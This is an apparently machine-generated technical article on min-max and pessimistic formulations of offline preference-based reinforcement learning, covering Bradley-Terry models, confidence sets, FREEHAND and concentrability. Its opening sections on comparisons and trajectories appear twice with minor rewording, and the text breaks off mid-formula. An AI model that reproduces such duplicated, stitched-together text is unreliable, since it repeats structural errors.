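# Two-player min-max formulations of preference-based reinforcement learning and their statistical guarantees

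## Learning from comparisons, and why a second player is added

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a decision-making system from comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a number called a reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In PbRL, the learner receives comparisons instead of a reward. A person, or a model standing in for a person, picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the learner must infer how to act from many such choices. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. Researchers have used PbRL for video games, robots and language models.

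The usual method has two stages. The first fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the second searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that scores well under that function. The fitted function is reliable only for behaviour that resembles the data, but the search favours any policy with a high score, even when the score is wrong. One family of methods therefore turns the search into a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses, within limits, whatever makes that policy look worst.

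### Trajectories, labels and the fitted reward

An episode lasts H steps. At each step h the agent observes a state s_h and takes an action a_h, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. This is an episodic Markov decision process, and the transition probabilities are its dynamics. The record τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is a trajectory. The true reward function r⋆ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return, r⋆(τ). The value of a policy π under any reward function r, written J(π, r), is the average of r(τ) over the trajectories that π produces.

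## Learning from comparisons, and why a second player is added

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a decision-making system from comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a number called a reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In PbRL, a person, or a model standing in for a person, instead picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the learner must infer from many such choices how to act. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. Researchers have used PbRL for video games, robots and language models.

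The usual method first fits a reward function to the comparisons, then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that scores well under that function. The fitted function is reliable only for behaviour that resembles the data, so the search can select a policy that scores well only because of errors in the function. One family of methods therefore turns the search into a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses, within limits, whatever makes that policy look worst.

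### Trajectories, labels and the fitted reward

In an episodic Markov decision process, each episode lasts H steps. At each step h, the agent observes a state s_h and takes an action a_h, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. The full record τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is a trajectory. The true reward function r⋆ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the sum along a trajectory is its return, r⋆(τ). The value of a policy π under a reward function r, written J(π, r), is the average of r(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also allows rewards that score a whole trajectory and do not split into steps. The best policy may then need to depend on the whole history of the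 episode.

The learner does not observe r⋆, but has M pairs of trajectories (τ⁰, τ¹) generated by a behaviour policy μ. Each pair has a label y that equals 1 if the comparator preferred τ¹ and 0 otherwise. Because labels are harder to obtain than trajectories, there is often also a larger pool of unlabelled trajectories, which still contain information about the dynamics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard set-up as a fixed collection of reward-free trajectories with preference labels on only some of them.

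To connect labels with returns, theorists assume a link function Φ, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1:

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = Φ(r⋆(τ¹) − r⋆(τ⁰)).

The common choice is the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. If two trajectories have equal returns, each is preferred 50% of the time. A trajectory is preferred about 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1, and about 99.3% of the time if it is higher by 5.

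Fitting the reward is then a form of logistic regression. For a candidate r, the log-likelihood of the labels is the sum over all pairs of

y · log σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)) + (1 − y) · log σ(r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)),

and the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is the candidate that makes this sum largest. The candidates come from a class of functions that the designer fixes in advance, for instance linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape. Most guarantees assume realizability, meaning that r⋆ itself belongs to the class.

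How much a comparison reveals depends on the slope of the link function. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the gap between two returns shifts the preference probability noticeably. Where it is flat, quite different gaps produce almost the same labels. The constant κ records the worst case: it is one over the smallest slope of Φ on the interval from −R to R, where returns lie between 0 and R. For the logistic link the slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is smallest at the two ends, and so

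κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

κ is about 5.1 at R = 1 and about 150 at R = 5. An error of 0.01 in a preference probability can therefore correspond to an error in the return gap of up to 0.05 at R = 1 and up to 1.5 at R = 5. Bounds often depend on κ squared, and in those cases going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the amount of data needed for the guarantee by roughly 875. This figure is pessimistic because it treats every pair as if its return gap were at the flat end of the curve.

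Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute the assumption that people judge clips by summed reward. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it hits, so it receives no penalty. In a second clip, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best available. This model predicted human choices in a grid-world task better than summed reward did. The objection is strongest for short clips. The two models coincide for complete trajectories with a common starting state, a terminal end state and deterministic dynamics. The objection therefore applies less to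 theorems about whole trajectories than to the accompanying experiments, which usually compare clips.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 10 to the return of every trajectory changes no preference probability, because the model depends only on differences between returns. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that this ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy's value rises by the same 10. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for discounted problems. Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to two kinds of change, neither of which affects which policy is best. One alters rewards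 on transitions that the agent can never reach, and the other moves reward between steps so that every complete trajectory's return shifts by the same constant.

The result relies on the comparator making mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer the size of the reward gap between two trajectories from how often the comparator errs. If the comparator never erred, we could learn only a ranking. Suppose trajectory A beats B and B beats C. This ranking doesn't tell us whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C, and choosing a policy in an environment with random dynamics means choosing among gambles of this kind.

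If the comparator sees clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no preference probability. But Knox and colleagues show that it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. For example, if every step in a maze has a reward of −1, the best policy leaves quickly, but adding 2 to each reward makes it best to stay as long as possible. With a fixed horizon of H steps, every episode collects the constant H times, so the best policy stays the same.

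For a game, the free constant matters even with a fixed horizon. Let a second player pick the reward function that gives π the lowest value. It could simply lower every return together, which leaves the fit to the labels untouched and has nothing to do with π. The remedy is to score the policy relative to a baseline:

J(π, r) − J(μ, r).

Zhan and colleagues subtract a reference value, which cancels any shift common to all returns. They do this because the data limit the uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' returns, but not about the return of one trajectory alone. The behaviour policy μ is a convenient reference because averaging r over the recorded trajectories estimates μ's value directly.

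### A language model as the one-step case

A language model fits this setting with H = 1 because the whole response counts as a single action, after which the episode ends. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) sets the problem up this way, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions.

| General setting | Language model with H = 1 |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Prompt x |
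| Policy π | The model's probabilities over responses y to x |
| Trajectory τ | The prompt with its complete response, (x, y) |
| Return r(τ) | The score r(x, y) |
| Behaviour policy μ | Reference model, usually the one before preference training |
| Labelled pair | Two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked |

There are no dynamics to learn here, so several later difficulties do not arise. The free constant can now differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and adding the same constant to both leaves the comparison unchanged. Subtracting the reference model's average score on the same prompts removes these constants too.

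The standard second stage for language models maximises the average of r̂ minus a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, which measures how much the two models' distributions over responses differ. The penalty also limits how much this maximisation exploits errors in r̂, but it discourages departures from the reference whether or not the comparisons support them.

### Sub-optimality and sample complexity

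The sub-optimality of a learned policy π̂ is

J(π_tar, r⋆) − J(π̂, r⋆),

where π_tar is the target policy, often the best one. Both values use the true reward, so nobody can compute this quantity from the comparisons. A theorem has to bound it. A sample complexity bound gives a number of comparisons that suffices for the sub-optimality to stay below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When the dynamics are known, the bound of Zhan and colleagues has M growing as

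C² · κ² · log(complexity of the reward class / δ) / ε².

Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. Enlarging the reward class requires few additional comparisons, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the complexity of the class. The factor C, a concentrability coefficient, measures how well the data cover the target policy's behaviour. If the data do not cover that behaviour at all, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy.

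Such a bound holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, and an easy problem may need far less data. A lower bound shows that on some problem no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound for a related setting, in which each trajectory comes with a single noisy numerical score. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, getting the error below ε can require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² when per-step rewards are visible. Their hard case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic dynamics, so the extra factor of H comes from compressing H rewards into one score, not from exploration or unknown dynamics.

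The same paper extends its algorithm from scores to comparisons and keeps the leading H² in the sub-optimality bound, multiplied by constants for the comparison model. These constants can also depend on episode length because they are defined over returns between 0 and H. For an unscaled logistic link, κ grows roughly as e^H over that range.

All this concerns offline learning, where the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. In the online setting, the learner runs policies, obtains comparisons of the results and decides what to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process as a sequence of rounds. An online learner must explore, but it can fill gaps in its knowledge by collecting more data. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the offline setting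 by the expense of having human experts answer in real time. Some methods lie between the two settings and let the learner run its policy in the environment without collecting new labels.

### Why the best-fitting reward can mislead

With a fixed dataset, more comparisons do not always make the policy that maximises r̂ a good one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the reward is linear in features of the actions. The dataset compares actions 1 and 2 many times but actions 2 and 3 only once. Action 3's true reward is higher than action 2's by 1, but it still loses a single comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. When that happens, r̂ ranks action 2 above action 3, and because the actions share features, the error also affects the estimated rewards of other actions. The policy that maximises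 r̂ then picks action 1 or 2, although the best choice is a fourth action that appears in none of the comparisons.

The resulting expected loss is at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1, which is above 0.1, and further comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not reduce it. A pessimistic version of the same estimator, which judges each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value, has an error that goes to zero. One comparison of actions 2 and 3 leaves both orderings plausible, so the pessimistic estimate for action 2 is computed as if the label were wrong.

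Finding the low estimate means minimising the same quantity that the policy is chosen to maximise, so in the min-max formulation a second player does the minimising.

### Zero-sum games, leaders and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The example below has two policies, A and B, and two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, that fit the data about equally well. Each entry is the policy's value above the baseline. The policy player maximizes this value and the reward player minimizes it.

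| | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 2 |

If the policy player must name one policy first, B is the safer choice because its worst case is 1, against 0 for A. If the reward player must name one reward function first, it picks r₂ and concedes 2. Each player therefore does better by moving second. This advantage disappears if both may randomise and each sees only the other's probabilities. Playing A with probability 1/4 earns 1.5 on average against either reward function, and choosing r₁ with probability 1/2 holds either policy to 1.5. This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the best worst case of one player equals the best worst case of the other in any finite zero-sum game with randomised choices. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing its own mixture alone.

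In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds to that commitment. In the table, a policy player who leads with the mixture above still secures 1.5 if the follower sees only the probabilities. If the follower also sees which policy was drawn, it answers A with r₂ and B with r₁, and the leader can get at most 1, by always playing B. Pásztor and colleagues use the second arrangement for language models. Their Follower sees the Leader's actual response, so without regularisation the game has a solution in which the Leader does not randomise.

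Learning algorithms usually solve a game by playing it repeatedly. A player's regret is the gap between what it earned over the rounds and what the best fixed choice would have earned against the same opposing moves. Suppose the reward functions alternate between r₁ and r₂, and the policy player always picks the best reply to the previous round's reward function. It plays A against r₂ and B against r₁, for an average of 0.5, while either policy held fixed would have averaged 1.5. Its regret is 1 per round and does not shrink. A no-regret update changes the policy more gradually, so that average regret goes to zero. Kang and Oh use exponential weights, as do Ren and Xie. This method multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. If the other player gives its best reply in every round, the average of the policies played has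 a worst-case value close to the best achievable.

### Two kinds of second player

The opponent in the table is a reward model, and the game against it has the form

max over π, min over plausible r, of J(π, r) − J(μ, r).

Methods differ in how they define which reward functions count as plausible. Some restrict the reward player to a confidence set of functions whose likelihood is close to the maximum, while others penalise the reward player for moving away from r̂. Kang and Oh write the penalised version as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows.

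The other kind of opponent is a rival policy. Here the payoff is the probability that a comparator prefers what π produces to what the rival π′ produces:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

This formulation has no reward function, so it allows cyclic preferences, which no reward function could reproduce. When the two policies move simultaneously, the solution is a minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. The payoff can also be something other than a preference probability. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) defines a zero-sum leader-follower game between two policies with a general utility function, and uses a variance as the utility in the game it proposes.

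The reward player represents the uncertainty about the reward that remains given the data, so its range of choices shrinks as informative comparisons accumulate. The other opponent, a rival policy, would still be needed with unlimited data, because the disagreement it exploits is in the preferences themselves.

### Three questions to ask of a method

Three questions about the game need separate answers: whether its exact solution has low sub-optimality, how many comparisons that takes, and whether the solution can be computed. Zhan and colleagues answer the first two with the bound above, but note that the max-min problem in their algorithm's planning step is computationally hard in general. Conversely, Kang and Oh note that the proof of convergence for the optimisation objective in Shen and colleagues' earlier game formulation for online PbRL does not necessarily yield a sample complexity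 guarantee.

The minimax theorem is of limited help in computing an equilibrium. It covers finite games with randomised choices, and extensions cover objectives that are concave for one player and convex for the other. With neural networks, the objective is generally neither concave nor convex in the weights, so an algorithm can cycle or stall even when the underlying game has an equilibrium. Games between policies have no true reward against which to measure sub-optimality, so analyses usually bound the distance from equilibrium instead.

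## Planning against the worst reward in a confidence set

A language model currently answers a prompt with response A, and its developers are considering two alternatives, B and C. People have compared B with A 1,000 times, but C with A only four times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' returns equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, which can be estimated by the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

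| Response | Wins against A | Fitted return above A | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 600 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | −1.2 |

A policy that maximises r̂ picks C, but four comparisons are weak evidence. If C and A were equally good, C would still have a 31% chance of winning at least three of them. The problem gets worse as the number of rarely tested responses grows. If ten responses are no better or worse than A and each is compared with it four times, the chance that at least one wins all four comparisons is about 48%. The fitted return of that response is then as high as the reward class allows.

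If a second player lowers each return to the bottom of its interval, B is worth 0.28 and C is worth −1.2, so the policy player picks B.

If C really is better, with a true return 1.10 above A's, the cautious choice of B loses about 0.69. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states more generally that, when choosing by lower bounds, the possible loss depends only on how far the best option's lower bound falls below its true value. If the fitted values are correct, that gap is 2.3 for C and 0.13 for B. Choosing by lower bounds can therefore miss a good option that the data barely cover, but it can't do much worse than a good option that the data cover well.

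### How FREEHAND works

FREEHAND, an algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole reward functions and to environments with many steps. Its basic version assumes known dynamics.

1. Fit the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ to the M labelled pairs.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is at least that of r̂ minus a tolerance ζ. These functions form the confidence set.
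3. Return the policy π̂ that solves

max over π, min over r in the confidence set, of J(π, r) − J(μ, r).

The same tolerance leaves a wider range where there are fewer comparisons. With ζ = 1.92, the standard cut-off for a 95% interval on one quantity, B's return can fall to 0.28 and C's to about −0.96. The table's figure of −1.2 comes from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with only four comparisons.

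The policy can also randomise between B and C. This helps slightly because a single tolerance limits how far the reward player can shift both returns together, so it can't give B and C their lowest values at once. The best mixture plays B about 98% of the time and C about 2%, which raises the guaranteed value from 0.28 to 0.29. At this equilibrium, the reward player chooses a reward function under which B and C are equally good.

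FREEHAND looks for a separate worst case for each policy, which *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), a study of offline learning with observed rewards, calls policy-centric pessimism. The alternative, value-centric pessimism, first picks the function whose highest value is lowest and then acts optimally for that function. To see why the difference matters, suppose the confidence set contains two reward functions. Under r₁, response X is worth 2 and response Y is worth 0. Under r₂, X is worth 0.9 and Y is worth 1. Value-centric pessimism selects r₂ and then picks Y, which is worth 0 if r₁ is correct. Policy-centric pessimism picks X, which is worth at least 0.9 in both cases.

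The baseline term J(μ, r) removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Suppose the term is left out, returns must lie between 0 and 5, and only A and C are available. The reward player can give A a return of 0, or give C a return of 0 by placing A at about 1. Both responses then have the same worst case, so the policy player has no reason to prefer A, the known response. With A as the baseline, A scores exactly 0 under every reward function and C's worst score is about −1, so the policy player chooses A.

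Estimating J(μ, r) from the recorded trajectories adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/M) to the guarantee. If the two trajectories in each pair come from different policies, Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of those policies as the baseline.

### The sub-optimality bound

Theorem 1 of the same paper assumes that the preference model is correct, that r⋆ belongs to the reward class and that all returns lie between 0 and R. With a suitable tolerance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

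J(π_tar, r⋆) − J(π̂, r⋆) ≤ c · C_r · κ · √(log(N_G/δ) / M).

- **π_tar** is any target policy, and the algorithm does not need to know which one.
- **C_r** measures how well the labelled pairs cover the difference between the target policy and the baseline. The next section defines it.
- **κ** is one over the smallest slope of the link function.
- **N_G** is the bracketing number of the reward class. It counts how many pairs of lower and upper functions one needs to enclose every candidate's preference probabilities to within 1/M. For linear rewards with d features, log N_G is roughly d times a logarithmic factor.
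- **c** is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The theorem does not give its value, so it shows how fast the error falls but not how many comparisons to buy.

The proof first shows that r⋆ is in the confidence set. For any fixed r in a class of K reward functions, the likelihood ratio is the probability that r assigns to the observed labels divided by the probability that r⋆ assigns to them. The average of this ratio over labels drawn from r⋆ is 1, because it sums the probabilities that r assigns to all possible labels. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Adding these probabilities over all K candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate has a log-likelihood more than log(K/δ) above that of r⋆, so a tolerance of log(K/δ) keeps r⋆ in the set.

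With δ = 0.05, this tolerance is 9.9 for K = 1,000 candidates and 16.8 for a million. The tolerance does not grow with M, but the likelihood gap between r⋆ and a wrong function grows with every informative comparison, so more data shrink the set. For infinite classes, the proof applies the same argument to the brackets.

The next step compares policies. Write Δ(π, r) for J(π, r) − J(μ, r), and L(π) for the minimum of Δ(π, r) over the confidence set. Since r⋆ is in the set, L(π) is never above Δ(π, r⋆). The sub-optimality of π̂ then satisfies

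Δ(π_tar, r⋆) − Δ(π̂, r⋆) ≤ Δ(π_tar, r⋆) − L(π̂) ≤ Δ(π_tar, r⋆) − L(π_tar).

The first inequality holds because L(π̂) is a valid lower estimate, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower estimate of all policies. The bound therefore depends only on how far the algorithm underestimates the target policy. The reward estimates can be badly wrong for other policies without affecting the bound, so the data need not cover every policy.

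The last step bounds that underestimate. Every function in the confidence set has nearly the same likelihood as r⋆. By a standard result, its preference probabilities therefore differ from those of r⋆ by an average squared error of order log(N_G/δ)/M on pairs like those in the data. The error in a return difference is at most κ times the error in the corresponding preference probability, so the root-mean-square error in return differences on these pairs is of order κ√(log(N_G/δ)/M). Multiplying by C_r bounds the error in comparing the target policy with the baseline, which gives the theorem.

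### No worse than the data

If the target policy is the baseline itself, C_r is zero and the bound becomes

J(π̂, r⋆) ≥ J(μ, r⋆).

A direct argument also shows that π̂ is at least as good as the baseline under the true reward r⋆. The baseline scores 0 against itself under every reward function, so the best worst-case score is at least 0. Since π̂ achieves this score and r⋆ is in the confidence set, the true advantage of π̂ over the baseline is also at least 0. This holds however few comparisons there are, but with little data the confidence set is large and the algorithm may return the baseline itself.

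The guarantee is relative to the average behaviour in the data. If half the recorded trajectories have a return of 0 and half have a return of 10, it ensures an expected return of at least 5. Doing better requires comparisons that show which trajectories are good. The guarantee also requires that the dynamics are known and that r⋆ is in the reward class. Using an average over recorded trajectories as the baseline introduces the sampling error above.

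### A formula for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* had already analysed a version of this game in which the reward player's problem has an explicit solution. Its method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, assumes the reward is θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a fixed list of d features and θ contains the weights to be learned. For a language model, φ could be the output of the network with its last layer removed.

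The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. Its shape depends on a matrix Σ, the average of x xᵀ over the labelled pairs, where x is the difference between the features of the two compared items. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data contain many feature differences and wide in directions where they contain few. Let z be the policy's average features minus a reference vector v, and let f be the radius of the ellipsoid. The policy's lowest value over the ellipsoid is

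θ̂·z − f · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

The policy player can maximise this formula without running a second player. If Σ has no inverse, the algorithm adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it.

In the example with A, B and C, let each response have its own feature and let v be the feature vector of A. The penalty for C is then about 16 times the penalty for B, because √(1000/4) ≈ 16. The algorithm ranks B above C once f exceeds about 0.05. The ellipsoid's shape depends only on the number of comparisons in each direction, and κ allows for the flattest part of the link function everywhere. FREEHAND's confidence set uses the likelihood itself, so its shape also depends on how steep the link function is for the pairs in the data.

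The reference vector v serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's baseline. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information only about the second weight, because the first feature cancels. With v = 0, the penalty for the first action includes the uncertainty about the first weight, so it grows without limit as λ goes to zero. With v = (1, 0), the square-root factor in the penalty is at most 1. The paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

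For a single-step problem, the sub-optimality is of order κ√((d + log(1/δ))/M) times the penalty's square-root factor, evaluated at the optimal policy. The same paper also reports a simulation of its four-action counterexample, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions for each sample size. As the number of comparisons grew, the error in θ̂ fell in the directions the comparisons covered, but only the pessimistic policy's sub-optimality shrank towards zero.

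With known dynamics, the method extends to whole trajectories by summing features over the steps. FREEHAND's bound recovers the linear result up to logarithmic factors and covers more general reward classes. The formula assumes fixed features, so if training also changes the layers that produce φ, the ellipsoid no longer describes the uncertainty in the reward.

### Penalising each trajectory separately

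Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward of each trajectory also avoids running a second player. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that cannot act in the environment but can ask a person to compare chosen trajectories. They start from a game in which the second player picks the worst plausible reward function and the worst plausible dynamics. Their algorithm then replaces this game with a single maximisation:

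max over π of the average of r̂(τ) − u_R(τ) − u_T(τ),

where the average is over trajectories generated by π in the fitted model of the dynamics. The reward penalty u_R(τ) is the largest difference between the returns that two functions in the confidence set assign to τ. The dynamics penalty u_T is based on the largest disagreement between plausible transition models at each state-action pair, multiplied by the maximum return.

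Penalizing each trajectory separately can be much more pessimistic than the min-max game. Suppose a policy produces trajectories X and Y equally often, and two reward functions are plausible. One assigns 2 to X and 0 to Y, and the other reverses these values. The policy's value is 1 under both, so the reward player can't lower it below 1. But if r̂ assigns 1 to each trajectory, the penalty for each is 2 and the policy scores −1. The score is lower because the penalties allow for both X and Y being bad at once, which isn't the case under either plausible reward function.

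The objective also has no baseline. In the example with A, B and C, suppose again that returns lie between 0 and 5. The undetermined constant lets all three returns shift together, so A and B each have a plausible range of about 4.7, and C has a range of 5. C's penalty is then only 0.3 larger than B's, which is less than C's fitted advantage of 0.69, so the algorithm picks C. If A's return is fixed at 0, B's penalty becomes about 0.25 and C's about 4.5, and the algorithm picks B, as it should. Pointwise penalties therefore work as intended only if the reward class, or some other convention, fixes the constant.

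Pace and colleagues prove a bound with a dynamics term that decreases with the number of recorded transitions and a reward term that decreases with the number of labelled pairs. Labelling more pairs of already recorded trajectories therefore reduces only the reward term.

### When the dynamics are unknown

FREEHAND-transition extends the original game to unknown dynamics. For each step of the episode, it fits a transition model to the recorded trajectories and keeps all models whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. The second player then chooses both a reward function r and a transition model P:

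max over π, min over plausible r and P, of J(π, r, P) − J(μ, r).

Here J(π, r, P) is the value of π under reward r and dynamics P. The baseline's value still comes from recorded trajectories, so the second player's choice of P affects only the value of the policy being evaluated.

Theorem 4 also assumes that the true transition probabilities belong to the model class. It bounds the sub-optimality by the bound of Theorem 1 plus

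c · H · R · C_P · √(log(H · N_P/δ) / M),

where N_P is the largest bracketing number among the transition model classes. C_P measures how well the recorded state-action pairs cover those that the target policy visits.

The factors H and R come from replacing the true dynamics with the model one step at a time, over H steps. Each replacement changes the next-state probabilities, which can change the expected return by at most R times the total difference in those probabilities. If that difference averages 0.01 per step, the error bound is 0.1R for a 10-step episode. For a 100-step episode, the bound is uninformative because it equals R, the largest possible return.

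Unknown dynamics also weaken the guarantee relative to the data. When the target policy is the baseline, C_r is still zero, but the dynamics term remains because the algorithm may evaluate the baseline under the wrong transition model and rank a worse policy above it. The theorem then shows only that the value of π̂ is at least the baseline's value minus the dynamics error.

### What makes the game hard to compute

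In FREEHAND, fitting r̂ is an ordinary training problem, and checking whether a reward function belongs to the confidence set only requires computing its likelihood. The planning step is harder because it is a nested search, in which evaluating each candidate policy requires solving a minimisation problem.

The planning step can be tractable, for example in a small environment with known dynamics and a separate reward for each state-action pair. A policy's value is then the sum of these rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits the pair, so it is linear in the rewards and in the visit frequencies. The confidence set is convex because the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the rewards. Standard convex optimisation can therefore solve the game.

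A neural-network reward model generally loses this convexity. A gradient-based search for the worst reward can then stop at a local minimum, which makes the policy look safer than it is. If this search ends ξ above the true minimum for a policy, and the outer search ends η below the true maximum, the sub-optimality bound grows by at most ξ + η. For neural networks, neither error generally has a useful bound.

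Large state spaces make the outer search difficult too. With a fixed reward function, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state given the value of what follows. In the game, the same reward function must apply to all steps, and the worst one depends on the whole policy. Changing the action at step 10 can change the worst-case rewards at step 1, so the algorithm cannot choose actions one step at a time.

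Trajectory-level rewards can require history-dependent policies, which are even harder to search. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be about 2.6 quadrillion histories by step 10, and a policy has to specify an action for each one.

When the dynamics are unknown, the minimisation is difficult even for a fixed policy and a fixed reward function. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities from different steps, so the policy's value is linear in any one step's transition model when the others are fixed, but not convex in all of them together. The full problem combines a search over policies with a joint search over reward functions and transition models. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on the reward function with a penalty, which allows gradient methods but does not guarantee that they find the solution.

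The same paper avoids the game when people compare actions rather than trajectories. The labels must reflect the return each action would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards. This is demanding for human labelers, who have to foresee the consequences of a single action. The learner fits the preferences and then picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. The guarantee requires data that cover the states the optimal policy visits and include comparisons with all available actions. It also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

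### Other uses of confidence sets

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence set to choose which comparisons to request, not to search for a worst-case reward. Its theoretical algorithm keeps the return functions whose differences on labelled pairs are close to those of the fitted function. For each of these functions, it finds the best policy using pessimistic value estimates, which allow for uncertain dynamics. It then requests a comparison between the two candidate policies whose relative value is most uncertain. In the earlier example, *OPRIDE* would favour collecting more labels for C, since C might be the best response, whereas FREEHAND can use only the labels already collected.

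In their experiments, Yang and colleagues replace the confidence set with several reward and value networks. They query the recorded trajectories on which these networks disagree most. To train the final policy, they average the learned rewards and give less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most. Because the paper assumes positive rewards, this lowers the estimated value, but it does not compute a worst case over plausible reward functions. They report strong performance with as few as ten queries on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks. These results support the practical version, whereas the theoretical guarantee concerns the algorithm with explicit confidence sets.

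Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a confidence set of policies instead. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate n expert demonstrations. It then keeps all policies whose trajectory distributions are close to that of the imitating policy, and learns online from preferences only within this set. The set's radius shrinks as 1/√n. For a fixed number of online rounds, the regret bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

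BRIDGE needs expert demonstrations because its confidence set contains only policies that behave like the demonstrator. FREEHAND can use mediocre data to find a much better policy, provided that the comparisons cover what that policy does.

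## How much of the target policy's behaviour the data must cover

FREEHAND's sub-optimality bound is proportional to C_r, which measures how well the labelled pairs cover the target policy. C_r depends on the reward class as well as the data, so we start with two simpler coefficients that compare only the target policy's behaviour with that in the data. We assume for now that both trajectories in every pair come from the behaviour policy μ.

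Trajectory concentrability compares whole episodes:

C_tr = max over τ of P(τ under π_tar) / P(τ under μ).

Per-step concentrability compares one state-action pair at a time:

C_st is the largest value, over all steps h, states s and actions a, of the ratio P(s_h = s, a_h = a under π_tar) / P(s_h = s, a_h = a under μ), where π_tar is the target policy.

The state-action coefficient C_st is never larger than the trajectory coefficient C_tr, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories through it. If no trajectory is more than C_tr times as likely under the target policy as in the data, then no state-action pair is either.

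C_tr can be far larger than C_st. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, a single state and two actions, a and b. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, and the target policy always picks a. Then C_st is 2. But the trajectory with twenty a's has probability 1 under the target policy and 1 in 1,048,576 under the behaviour policy, so C_tr is over a million.

Proposition 2 of Zhan and colleagues generalises this, stating that for any C ≥ 1 and any horizon H there is a problem with C_st = C and C_tr = C^H. The construction in the proof makes C_tr infinite, because its data never contain the target policy's trajectory. The proposition is still true, since a behaviour policy that plays action a with probability 1/C at every step gives C_tr = C^H.

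### The coefficient in FREEHAND's bound

For a candidate reward function r, let e(τ) = r⋆(τ) − r(τ) be its error on a trajectory. With μ as the baseline, C_r is the largest value, over all r in the reward class, of

(average of e under π_tar − average of e under μ) / √(average of (e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))² over pairs from μ),

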